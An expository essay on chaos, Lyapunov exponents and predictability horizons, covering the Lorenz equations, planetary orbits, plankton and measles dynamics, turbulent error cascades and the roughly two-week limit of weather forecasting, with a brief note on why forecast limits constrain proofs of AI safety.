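# Chaos, predictability horizons and the limits of bottom-up simulation

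## What chaos is and why it limits forecasts

Chaos is deterministic motion that stays bounded while nearby starting states separate exponentially on average. Deterministic means that the present state completely determines every later one. The weather is the best-known example, but the motion of planets, plankton populations and a steel ball bouncing between posts can also be chaotic. Because small differences grow so quickly, an error in the starting state too small for any instrument to detect will eventually spoil a forecast, even if the equations are perfect.

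This limit matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause harm. Such a proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The proof can extend only as far into the future as that model can forecast.

### The basic terms

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it does next. For a swinging pendulum, those numbers are its angle and its speed. If each number has its own axis on a graph, every possible state is a point, and the path the system follows through these points over time is its trajectory.

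A real pendulum loses energy to friction. This loss, called dissipation, eventually leaves the pendulum hanging still, however hard it was first pushed. The resting state is the pendulum's attractor, the set of states that a system settles towards and then moves within. A clock pendulum's attractor is a loop of states, because the clock's weight replaces the energy lost to friction and the same swing repeats indefinitely.

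An invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged, and it gives the system's long-run statistics. For example, once milk has spread evenly through coffee, further stirring moves the milk but keeps it evenly spread.

Bottom-up simulation means computing large-scale behaviour by following the small-scale parts and their laws, for example by tracking each molecule of air in a room. Coarse-graining means describing the system by fewer, larger-scale or slower variables, such as the room's temperature and pressure, and dropping the rest. Mogavero and Laskar (2021), in *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets*, replaced each planet with a ring of matter spread along its orbit and followed only the slow turning and stretching of the rings. Coarse-graining can greatly reduce the computation needed by allowing longer time steps. Laskar (2012),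 in *Is the Solar System Stable?*, notes that a conventional calculation including Mercury has to advance half a day at a time, while his averaged equations allow steps of about 500 years.

That saving makes it practical to run an ensemble, which is a set of many model runs with slightly different starting states or random terms, used to estimate the distribution of outcomes. Laskar ran 1,000 versions of the Solar System over five billion years, and Mercury's orbit became very elongated in about 1% of them. That fraction estimates the probability of such an orbit, although no single run is a forecast of Mercury's path.

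### Lorenz's three equations

The standard example of chaos comes from meteorology. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, considered a layer of fluid with a warm lower surface and a cool upper one, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. Building on work by Barry Saltzman, he coarse-grained the whole flow down to three numbers:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

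X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal diffusivity, r is the strength of the heating divided by the strength at which motion begins, and b depends on the proportions of the circulating cells. Lorenz set σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, which remain the standard values. Steady circulation is unstable at these values because r exceeds a threshold of about 24.74.

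Lorenz started the system close to rest and advanced it on a computer at about one step per second. After an early surge, the flow oscillated regularly, each swing slightly stronger than the last, until about step 1,650. After that, the circulation reversed direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after three or more. The heating was constant, so the irregularity came from the equations.

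Every trajectory of these equations ends up inside a fixed bounded region. Dissipation also shrinks any small cloud of starting states to about 0.00007 of its volume in a single circuit. Neighbouring states can still separate as the cloud shrinks, because it flattens into a sheet and can stretch along the sheet even as it thins. Lorenz concluded that the attractor has no volume and consists of infinitely many such sheets packed extremely close together.

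To see how errors grow on it, he compared successive peaks in Z and found that each almost exactly determined the next. He then studied a simplified version of this rule for a number M between 0 and 1. If M is below one half, the next value is 2M; if it is above, the next value is 2 − 2M. A small error doubles at every step, so an error of one part in a million fills the whole range after about 20 steps, and the forecast fails. The rule's long-run statistics are still known exactly. Values that land in any short interval come from two intervals, each half as wide, so numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 stay evenly spread. This even distribution is the rule's invariant measure.

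Lorenz also gave a general argument that does not rely on computer simulation. A bounded system with a finite number of variables must eventually come arbitrarily close to a state it has occupied before. If nearby states stayed close, the system would repeat its history from then on. So in a system that never settles into repetition, nearby states must diverge. For the atmosphere, this rules out precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future unless the present state is known exactly.

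Lorenz acknowledged that three numbers cannot reproduce a strongly circulating fluid, and he regarded the evidence from a finite computer run as strong but short of proof. He also could not say how far away the "sufficiently distant" future was for the real atmosphere; he thought it might be a few days or a few centuries. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out that the word "chaos" does not occur in Lorenz's paper; it came into use later.

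### The Lyapunov exponent and the horizon

To turn "sooner or later" into a number, one needs the speed at which errors grow. Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. In a chaotic system the distance after a time t is, on average, about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which tiny differences between two states grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a difference grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A negative exponent means that nearby states converge. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) adds a necessary caution, which is that the exponential law holds only while the difference is small. Two states on a bounded attractor cannot get further apart than the attractor is wide.

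The predictability horizon is the lead time after which a forecast of a named quantity, to a named tolerance, is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. Call the tolerance Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when the error has grown to Δ, so that δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. A thousandfold better measurement divides the initial error δ₀ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ to the horizon, or about 6.9 Lyapunov times. Each further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount. Halving λ would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system, and better instruments do not change it.

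*Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) estimates that the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, and that a difference of 1 millimetre grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 163 million years. This matches the formula, since the ratio of the two lengths is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, whose natural logarithm is 32.6, and 32.6 times 5 million is 163 million. Knowing the positions to a thousandth of a millimetre would add about 35 million years. Forecasting a position to within 150 metres half a billion years ahead would require a starting error of less than 10⁻⁴¹ metres, whereas an atomic nucleus is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across.

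The formula uses the same λ for errors of every size. But in flows with many scales, the smallest errors grow fastest, so the horizon may stay finite no matter how small the initial error is. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* traces this argument to a 1969 paper by Lorenz.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is a convenient test case because each step needs only school geometry. ChaosBook, an online textbook, uses it to introduce most of its concepts. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, works through a simplified version. A ball moves without friction on a flat board among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres. The gaps between the disks are L = 5 centimetres wide.

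Two balls approach the same disk of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, they hit its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference to at least 2d/R. By the time the balls cross the gap L to the next disk, their paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which here is 5.

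An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. With a more realistic starting error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast lasts about six bounces. Reducing that error ten-thousandfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six more.

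Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest starting error possible in principle, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. That limit seems too strict. For a ball of about 80 grams, the principle would permit a starting error nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would extend the horizon to a little over 20 bounces. The atom's width is still a reasonable practical limit, because the surfaces of the ball and disks are made of atoms. The choice hardly affects the conclusion, since making the starting error ten million times smaller less than doubles the horizon.

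### Telling chaos from noise

The Lorenz equations and mathematical models of pinball are chaotic, but irregular ups and downs in measurements from nature may equally come from chance. A chaotic system restarted from exactly the same state will follow exactly the same path, unlike a random system.

Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, had to distinguish chaos from noise. They kept a food web from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank under constant light and temperature and counted the populations twice a week for more than six years. The populations still rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more. Forecasts a few days ahead explained 70 to 90% of the variation for most species, but forecasts 15 to 30 days ahead were much weaker. A regular cycle with counting errors would not produce that decline, because its forecasts are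 equally good at every lead time. A linear system under random shocks would produce it, so the team compared a nonlinear model with the best linear one. The nonlinear model did significantly better after only a few time steps.

They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways. Measuring how fast similar stretches of the data separated gave 0.057 per day, though noise can also drive such stretches apart. A deterministic model fitted to the data gave 0.04, with a lower confidence bound of 0.03. Noise does not inflate the second estimate, but that estimate is only as accurate as the model. The case for chaos is fairly convincing because both estimates are positive and the methods have different weaknesses.

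Chance and chaos can also occur together. In the model in *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings*, random variation in water temperature can make a plankton community chaotic when it would otherwise be steady.

Whether a system is chaotic may depend on a small detail. In *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016) fitted one epidemic model to 20 years of measles counts from each of 80 cities. All 40 cities in England and Wales had negative Lyapunov exponents, which indicate no chaos, while most of the 40 American cities had positive ones, which indicate chaos. The decisive difference was a slightly longer summer lull in transmission in the United States, probably because of school holidays. Simulations of the English and Welsh cities reproduced the recorded epidemics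 from a wide range of starting conditions, but results for the American cities depended on the exact share of people still susceptible to measles, which nobody could estimate precisely enough.

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can move regularly or chaotically at the same energy, depending on how it starts, so no single Lyapunov time describes it. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti found in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum* (2023) that regular motion predominates at low and high energies, with abundant chaos in between.

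| System | Lyapunov time | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball among three disks | About 0.6 of a bounce, or less | At most about 12 bounces from an atom-sized error | Heninger |
| Plankton in a tank | About 18 to 25 days | 15 to 30 days | Benincà and colleagues |
| Inner Solar System | About 5 million years | Practically impossible to predict beyond 100 million years | Laskar |
| Measles, most large US cities, 1920–1940 | Finite (positive exponent) | Too short for long-range forecasts | Dalziel and colleagues |
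| Measles, England and Wales, 1944–1964 | None (negative exponent) | No limit from chaos | Dalziel and colleagues |
| Double pendulum | Varies with energy and start | No single figure | Cabrera and colleagues |

The plankton horizon is only about one Lyapunov time, compared with up to 20 for the planets. According to the formula, this difference reflects how precisely people know the starting state. Astronomers know the planets' positions to within a tiny fraction of the size of their orbits, whereas even the initial plankton counts are rough.

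The figures also depend on what the model includes and how the horizon is defined. *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (2024) puts the horizon for the Earth's detailed orbit at about 70 million years with the planets alone, and about 10 million years less when close encounters between large asteroids are included. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* defines the horizon for the same plankton data as the time when forecasts explain less than 60% of the variation, an arbitrarily chosen threshold. By this measure, the smallest organisms had only short horizons, while the horizons of larger organisms varied widely.

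A chaotic system can hold together long after its details become unpredictable. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) compares the Lyapunov time of 5 million years with a half-life for Mercury's orbit of 30 to 40 billion years. Nobody can calculate where Mercury will be in 200 million years, but it will almost certainly still be orbiting the Sun.

### The average rate and the rate at a given moment

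The Lyapunov exponent is an average over a very long trajectory, and the rate at which an error grows at a given moment may be quite different. In Lorenz's sequence of peaks, an error in one peak is multiplied by the slope of the curve that links it to the next. After several peaks, the error has grown by the product of the slopes along the way. The exponent per peak is the long-run average of the logarithms of those slopes. When the next few slopes are gentle, a forecast stays accurate for longer than the exponent would suggest.

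Short calculations can therefore mislead. *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024) argues that one published Lyapunov time for the inner planets is three to five times too short, possibly because the computation ended too early and captured only local rates. Errors can also grow for a while in a system that is not chaotic. For measles in London between 1897 and 1991, *Long-term dynamics of measles in London* gives an overall exponent of −0.04, with local exponents that are positive at some points of the cycle and negative at others. A horizon calculated from the overall exponent is thus a typical value, and a forecast made on a particular day may stay accurate for much longer or fail much sooner.

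## How small errors grow into large ones in turbulent flow

A turbulent fluid contains eddies (swirling motions) of many sizes, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. A gust at a street corner lasts seconds, while a storm system lasts days. The formula T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀) assumes a single growth rate λ, so it does not hold for turbulent flow. An error in the small eddies grows quickly and then spreads to larger ones. Under some conditions it reaches the largest eddies within a fixed time, however small the eddies it starts in. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it sets a predictability horizon that better measurements cannot extend.

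### Lorenz's argument of 1969

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that an observer could not tell certain deterministic fluids from random ones. Within a finite time, two states that differ by a small observational error would become as different as two states chosen at random, and shrinking the error would not lengthen that time. By contrast, his three equations of 1963 leave out the interaction between scales, and a forecaster using them can reach any desired horizon by making the initial error small enough.

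Errors in turbulent flow spread from small eddies to larger ones, one scale at a time. If two copies of the atmosphere differ only in their 1-metre eddies, then after roughly the time such an eddy takes to turn over once, the 1-metre eddies in the two copies are as different as two eddies picked at random. The error at that scale has saturated, meaning it can grow no further. But the 1-metre eddies push on the 2-metre eddies around them, so those begin to differ too, and their error saturates after about one 2-metre turnover time. The error then spreads to 4 metres, 8 metres and so on.

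Lorenz derived an equation for the average error energy at each scale from the equation for two-dimensional flow, rather than simulating the flow directly. Each scale covers a factor of two in length. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the calculation in *Atmospheric predictability*. Lorenz's error equation is linear, so by itself it would let errors grow forever. The calculation therefore holds the error at each scale constant once it reaches its maximum, and treats it as a constant source of error for the scales that have not yet reached theirs. For a flow with about the size and energy of the atmosphere, Lorenz obtained predictability horizons of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

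### Adding up the turnover times

Whether the total time is finite depends on how quickly the turnover times shrink towards small scales, and this depends on the energy spectrum E(k), which describes how the flow's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Here k is the wavenumber, which is inversely proportional to the eddy's length ℓ. Eddies of wavenumber k have a speed u with u² ≈ kE(k), and they turn over in a time

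τ ≈ 1/(ku) ≈ [k³E(k)]^(−1/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3), so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3), or ℓ^(2/3). Halving the length multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ₀, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

T ≈ τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₀

The first eleven terms, which cover a thousandfold range of lengths, make up more than 99% of this total. A forecaster who knew every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size could therefore extend the forecast by less than 0.02 τ₀ by measuring all the smaller ones. In ordinary chaos, however, each thousandfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

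With a k^(−3) spectrum, the turnover time is the same at every scale. Each halving of the initial error's scale therefore adds the same amount of time to the predictability horizon, so the horizon has no upper limit.

| Energy spectrum | Effect of halving the length on turnover time | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | Multiplied by 0.63 | 2.7 τ₀ |
| k^(−7/3) | Multiplied by 0.79 | 4.8 τ₀ |
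| k^(−3) | Unchanged | Infinite |

Lorenz's computed saturation times followed this pattern for the two shallower spectra, and he extrapolated to the third. Leung and colleagues reran his model and confirmed the result for k^(−5/3). In their rerun for k^(−3), however, the times shrank by about 3% per halving, which would make the sum finite. In five pairs of direct simulations of two-dimensional flow, the times shrank by about 15% per halving. They could not explain the disagreement. The direct simulations covered only four or five doublings of scale in the relevant range, which is little evidence for how an infinite series behaves, so the k^(−3) case is best regarded as borderline.

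The same sum limits how far ahead finer weather models can forecast. Tim Palmer, writing in Physics Today, considers a model that forecasts storms seven days ahead with perfect observations, so its only errors come from features smaller than its grid boxes. If errors grow twice as fast at each newly resolved scale, halving the width of the boxes extends the forecast to 10.5 days, halving it again extends the forecast to 12.25 days, and infinitely many halvings would extend it to only 14 days.

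### A growth rate that depends on the size of the error

In the 1990s Erik Aurell, Guido Boffetta, Angelo Vulpiani and colleagues introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which also covers errors that are not tiny. To calculate it, one measures the average time t_r(δ) that an error takes to grow from size δ to size rδ, where r is a fixed factor such as 2, and sets

λ(δ) = ln r / t_r(δ)

For very small δ, the growth rate λ(δ) equals the ordinary Lyapunov exponent. In a flow with a k^(−5/3) energy spectrum, an eddy of size ℓ has a speed proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so its turnover time is proportional to the square of its speed. A velocity error of size δ lies mostly in eddies whose speed is about δ, because errors in the smaller, slower eddies have already saturated. The error's growth rate is inversely proportional to the turnover time of those eddies, so λ(δ) = A/δ², where A is a constant,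 and halving the error quadruples its growth rate.

To find the horizon, one adds up the time the error spends at each size:

T = ∫ dδ / (δ λ(δ)), from δ₀ to Δ

The predictability horizon is the time an error takes to grow from its initial size δ₀ to the largest tolerable size Δ. If the exponential growth rate λ is constant, the horizon is (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), which grows without limit as δ₀ shrinks. If smaller errors grow faster, with λ(δ) = A/δ² for an error of size δ and a constant A, the horizon is (Δ² − δ₀²)/(2A), which rises only to Δ²/(2A) as δ₀ shrinks to zero.

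### The two ranges of the atmosphere

The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum, with energy falling off roughly as k^(−3) for weather systems larger than about 400 kilometres and roughly as k^(−5/3) for smaller ones. The sum is still finite because convergence depends only on the small-scale end of the series.

For a rough calculation, suppose that the largest patterns are 6,400 kilometres across and that the spectrum changes abruptly at 400 kilometres. Errors take the same time τ to grow through each of the scales of 6,400, 3,200, 1,600 and 800 kilometres, and 2.7τ to grow through all the scales from 400 kilometres down. The total is 6.7τ, and the scales below 10 kilometres account for about 0.17τ of it, or 2.5%.

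The real change is less abrupt. In *Impact of the mesoscale range on error growth*, Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2020) simulated two-dimensional flows with this mixed spectrum and found that the k^(−3) range largely suppresses fast error growth in the first tenfold range of scales below the break. Fast growth appeared only when the model could resolve features about 20 kilometres across, which requires a grid spacing of a few kilometres. Turnover times just below 400 kilometres therefore probably shrink more slowly than the rough calculation assumes, which would lengthen the horizon somewhat.

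Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, found both kinds of growth in a detailed global simulation. For the first two days, errors grew as in k^(−5/3) turbulence, mainly through rising moist air and other processes at scales of tens to hundreds of kilometres. From then until day 13, they grew as in k^(−3) turbulence, along with the large weather systems.

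### Whether the fluid equations have a strict butterfly effect

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" for the finite barrier to prediction in his 1969 paper, and that popular accounts wrongly attach it to the simpler sensitivity to initial conditions in his 1963 equations. The barrier implies that the forecast does not depend continuously on the starting state. Beyond a certain time, the forecast does not approach the true outcome, however closely the starting state approaches the true one.

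For two-dimensional flow with viscosity, mathematicians have proved the opposite. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, satisfy a bound of the form

error at time T ≤ L(T) × initial error

where L(T) is finite. A small enough initial error therefore keeps the forecast accurate for as long as one likes. Leung and colleagues reconciled this proof with Lorenz's result by examining L(T). It increases exponentially with the squared velocity gradients in the flow, and when the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), the smallest eddies dominate those gradients. Each refinement of the model therefore increases L(T) exponentially. Confining the initial error to smaller eddies reduces it only by a power of their size, which is far too slow to compensate.

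This continues until the model resolves the scale at which viscosity smooths the flow. Atmospheric models are at least seven orders of magnitude too coarse for that, so the barrier applies to any errors that forecasters could realistically reduce, even though the exact two-dimensional equations have no barrier. Palmer, Döring and Seregin call this an asymptotic form of the effect. They also describe it as intermittent in the atmosphere, so it does not limit every forecast equally.

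No comparable proof exists in either direction for three-dimensional flow. Palmer wrote in Physics Today in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations have a strict barrier. The question is related to the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on whether smooth, unique solutions always exist.

### Thermal noise as the initial error

Air would contain small random disturbances even if we measured it perfectly, because its molecules are always moving. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, investigated whether this thermal noise alone could make large eddies unpredictable. They used figures from the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where eddies up to 1 kilometre across move at 3.4 metres per second. The Reynolds number there, which compares a flow's inertia with its viscosity, is about 230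 million. Relative to the large eddies, the noise term in the equations has a strength of about 10⁻³⁹, so leaving it out would seem harmless.

Full simulations with thermal noise reach Reynolds numbers of only about 500 for such flows. The team therefore used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of one size by a single complex number, with each size half the previous one. Only about 21 halvings separate 1 kilometre from the half-millimetre scale at which viscosity dominates, so a short list of numbers can represent the whole flow.

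Every run in the ensemble started from the same exact state but had different random noise. The runs separated first at the smallest scales, and the differences then spread to larger ones. Eddies larger than about 10 centimetres became random after 3.4 of their own turnover times, not far from the 2.7 given by the simple sum. With the atmospheric figures, this is about 2 seconds for 10-centimetre eddies and 17 minutes for 1-kilometre eddies.

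The noise triggered this randomness but did not determine its statistics. As the team raised the Reynolds number, the distribution of eddy speeds at a given scale settled into a fixed, broad shape, which was the same for two different kinds of noise. Its width was 10,000 to 100,000 times the direct effect of thermal noise at that scale. The distribution was predictable after a finite time, even though individual runs were not. In ordinary chaos, an ensemble approaches such universal statistics only as time goes to infinity.

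Noise can in principle be too weak to have this effect. Below the size of the smallest eddies, errors grow only exponentially, by a factor of about e each time those eddies turn over. The smallest eddies turn over about √Re times while the largest turn over once, where Re is the Reynolds number, so delaying the randomness by one turnover of the largest eddies requires an initial error about e^(√Re) times smaller. Bandak and colleagues estimate the threshold at roughly e^(−√Re). For the air near the ground, that is around 10^(−6,500), and thermal noise is far stronger.

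Physicists call this behaviour spontaneous stochasticity: the outcome remains random even in the limit where viscosity and noise both vanish. A one-line equation shows how that can happen. Let x be the size of the largest eddies that the error has reached, and let it grow at a rate proportional to those eddies' speed. In suitable units,

dx/dt = x^(1/3)

If x starts at x₀, it reaches 1 at time 1.5(1 − x₀^(2/3)). Starting from one millionth, this takes 1.4999 units of time, and the time approaches 1.5 as x₀ approaches zero. If x₀ is exactly zero, x can stay at zero forever or leave at any moment and still satisfy the equation, so the equation no longer determines what happens. Mathematicians have proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, similarly have infinitely many solutions from some rough starting states.

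Researchers choose the couplings in a shell model for convenience, so the result might not apply to a real physical system. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (Tuteri and Freitas, 2026) studies a chain of pendulums that follows Newton's laws and that an engineer could in principle build. Each rod is half as long as the one above it and carries half the mass. The simulation leaves out gravity, drives the top two rods in opposite directions, and applies friction and thermal noise at the joints. Energy passes down the chain to smaller and smaller rods, as it passes to smaller and smaller eddies in turbulence.

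Tuteri and Freitas ran each of 64 starting states of a chain of rods 128 times with different noise. Differences between the runs spread from the smallest rods to the large ones in about 0.3 of a large-rod period, or about 1.9 large-rod turnover times. This is close to the estimate obtained by assuming that each step up the chain takes one turnover time. Turnover time is proportional to rod length, which halves at each step down the chain, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 large-rod turnover times. The close match is partly luck, because each step takes only roughly one turnover time.

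The two studies make the mechanism credible well beyond Lorenz's equations, but both are numerical. Tuteri and Freitas have not yet tested whether the large-scale statistics converge as friction vanishes and the chain lengthens. Bandak and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Rigorous proofs of spontaneous stochasticity exist only for some simpler models.

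### Objections to Lorenz's model

An obvious weakness of Lorenz's 1969 model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with the spectrum of three-dimensional turbulence. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, addressed this by changing the underlying equations. They found that the slope of the spectrum affects predictability much more than the choice of equations does, which largely answers the objection.

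Other omissions are harder to dismiss. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* points out that the model's underlying equation omits dissipation and the baroclinic processes by which storms draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. The model also treats every place and direction alike. *One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities* adds that the model's equations are linear and ill-conditioned, meaning that small numerical changes can greatly alter the solution. These criticisms weaken the case for the specific horizons Lorenz calculated more than they weaken the series argument, which requires only that turnover times are shorter at smaller scales and that errors pass from one scale to the next.

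Errors in the atmosphere may not grow by passing from small eddies to large ones, however. Lloveras, Tierney and Durran, in *Mesoscale Predictability in Moist Midlatitude Cyclones Is Not Sensitive to the Slope*, simulated two kinds of storm with markedly different spectra and added small temperature errors at several scales. Over 36 hours, neither the slope of the spectrum nor the scale of the initial error made much difference. Moist air rising along the fronts amplified the errors at all scales at once. The simulations were too short and covered too small an area to test the predictability horizon for the largest patterns, but they are direct evidence against applying the turbulence argument unchanged to storms.

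Molecular friction does not, in general, stop small-scale errors from growing. In the shell model of Bandak and colleagues, noise at the scales where friction dominates was enough to randomise the largest eddies. Friction may still dissipate a disturbance as small as a single flap of a butterfly's wings. For this reason, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) conclude in *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas.

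In actual forecasts, errors at the smallest scales may matter less than errors at large ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial differences between runs were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that these large-scale errors may often limit regional weather forecasts well before errors from the smallest eddies could.

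## How far ahead weather can be predicted

Forecasters distinguish practical predictability, which is how far ahead they can forecast with present models and data, from intrinsic predictability, which is how far ahead they could forecast with nearly perfect ones. For the large weather systems of the middle latitudes, the standard estimates are about 10 days for practical predictability and about 15 days for intrinsic predictability. Two studies from 2026 give much larger numbers, 33 days and 129 days, though neither is a forecast range in the usual sense.

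### Measuring the horizon

Researchers can't rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different state, so they rerun a model of it. In an identical-twin experiment, they run the same model twice from slightly different starting states and treat one run as the truth and the other as the forecast. Both runs use the same equations, so the forecast has no model error, and all of its error comes from the starting state. The error grows until it saturates, when the two runs are no more alike than two random states from the same season.

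Forecast error saturates gradually, so researchers have to choose a threshold. According to Li, most studies use the time when the error exceeds 95% of its final value, and some use 71%. The final value is the typical difference between two unrelated states, which is √2 σ for a quantity that varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation σ. Always predicting the seasonal average gives a typical error of σ, which is 71% of √2 σ, so beyond this threshold the seasonal average is the better forecast.

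For forecasts of real weather, the usual measure is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is a departure from the average for the time of year. If f and o are the forecast and observed anomalies at each point on a map, after subtracting their averages over the whole map, the anomaly correlation is

ACC = Σ w f o / √(Σ w f² × Σ w o²)

where w is the area that each point represents. The correlation is 1 if the two patterns match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Forecasters usually apply it to the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, and by convention they count a forecast as skilful while the correlation is at least 0.6.

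The two kinds of threshold are closely related. If the forecast and observed anomalies have the same typical size σ, the mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ACC), which gives these equivalents:

| Threshold | Anomaly correlation | Error as a share of its final value |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional limit of skill | 0.6 | 63% |
| No better than the seasonal average | 0.5 | 71% |
| Near-complete saturation | 0.1 | 95% |

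A forecast that barely passes the 95% test is almost worthless, so horizons based on saturation tend to be longer than those based on a correlation of 0.6. Saturation times also vary greatly between models. Encyclopedia.pub cites a saturation time of about 100 days, from an extended version of a simple model that Lorenz published in 1965.

### The origin of the two-week figure

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week limit on weather prediction to work done before Lorenz's 1969 paper, which meteorologists often credit for it. The earlier work used a general circulation model, a computer simulation of the whole atmosphere. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues, studying whether a worldwide observing programme was feasible, reported that errors in such a model doubled every five days and concluded that the limit was about two weeks. *Revisiting Lorenz's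 and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) attributes the five-day doubling time to the Mintz–Arakawa model.

An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The two-week estimate therefore holds only if the starting error is about one-seventh of the largest tolerable error. Each halving of the starting error would add five days.

Lorenz's 1969 calculation gives a fixed limit that depends strongly on the size of the weather pattern. In his results, reproduced in *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction* (Mu, Duan and Qin, 2025), the limit is 16.8 days for patterns 40,000 kilometres long, the circumference of the Earth. It falls to 10.1 days at 20,000 kilometres, 5.6 days at 10,000 and 3.2 days at 5,000, a typical wavelength for mid-latitude storm systems. Forecasters already predict those systems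 much further ahead than 3.2 days, so Lorenz's model underestimated the limit for storms. It matches Charney's figure only for the largest patterns.

Mu and colleagues note that nobody has proved the two-week limit mathematically, and they suggest that widespread, persistent weather, such as a severe winter cold spell, may be predictable further ahead.

### Forecasts from nearly perfect starting states

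Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated both kinds of predictability with a single model, the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres. They ran ensembles of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of ensembles, the starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's actual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, and in the other by a tenth as much.

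| Starting differences | Saturation of the ensemble's spread | Anomaly correlation falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Present uncertainty | 10–12 days | About 10 days |
| One-tenth of present uncertainty | 14–15 days | 13–15 days |

Reducing the starting error tenfold would extend forecasts by three to five days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 20% reduction would add one day and a 50% reduction would add two. The practical limit was about seven days 30 years earlier. Small features become unpredictable much sooner, even when the starting state is nearly perfect. Errors saturated in less than 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometres, and in less than 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 kilometres.

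To see whether still better observations would help, the team fitted the error growth to the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a fraction of its final value, a is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems, and b is a steady supply of new error from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth at saturation. Solving the equation for the time an error takes to grow from ε₀ to a tolerance Δ gives

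T = [1/(a + b)] ln{(aΔ + b)(1 − ε₀) / [(aε₀ + b)(1 − Δ)]}

As ε₀ shrinks, T increases without limit if b is zero, as in ordinary chaos, but levels off if b is positive. It levels off once aε₀ is much smaller than b, because the small scales then add far more error than the initial measurement did. With the fitted values, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ gave almost the same curve as the ensembles with reduced uncertainty. Reducing the starting error further might add only hours or even minutes to T, if the equation still holds for errors much smaller than any the team simulated.

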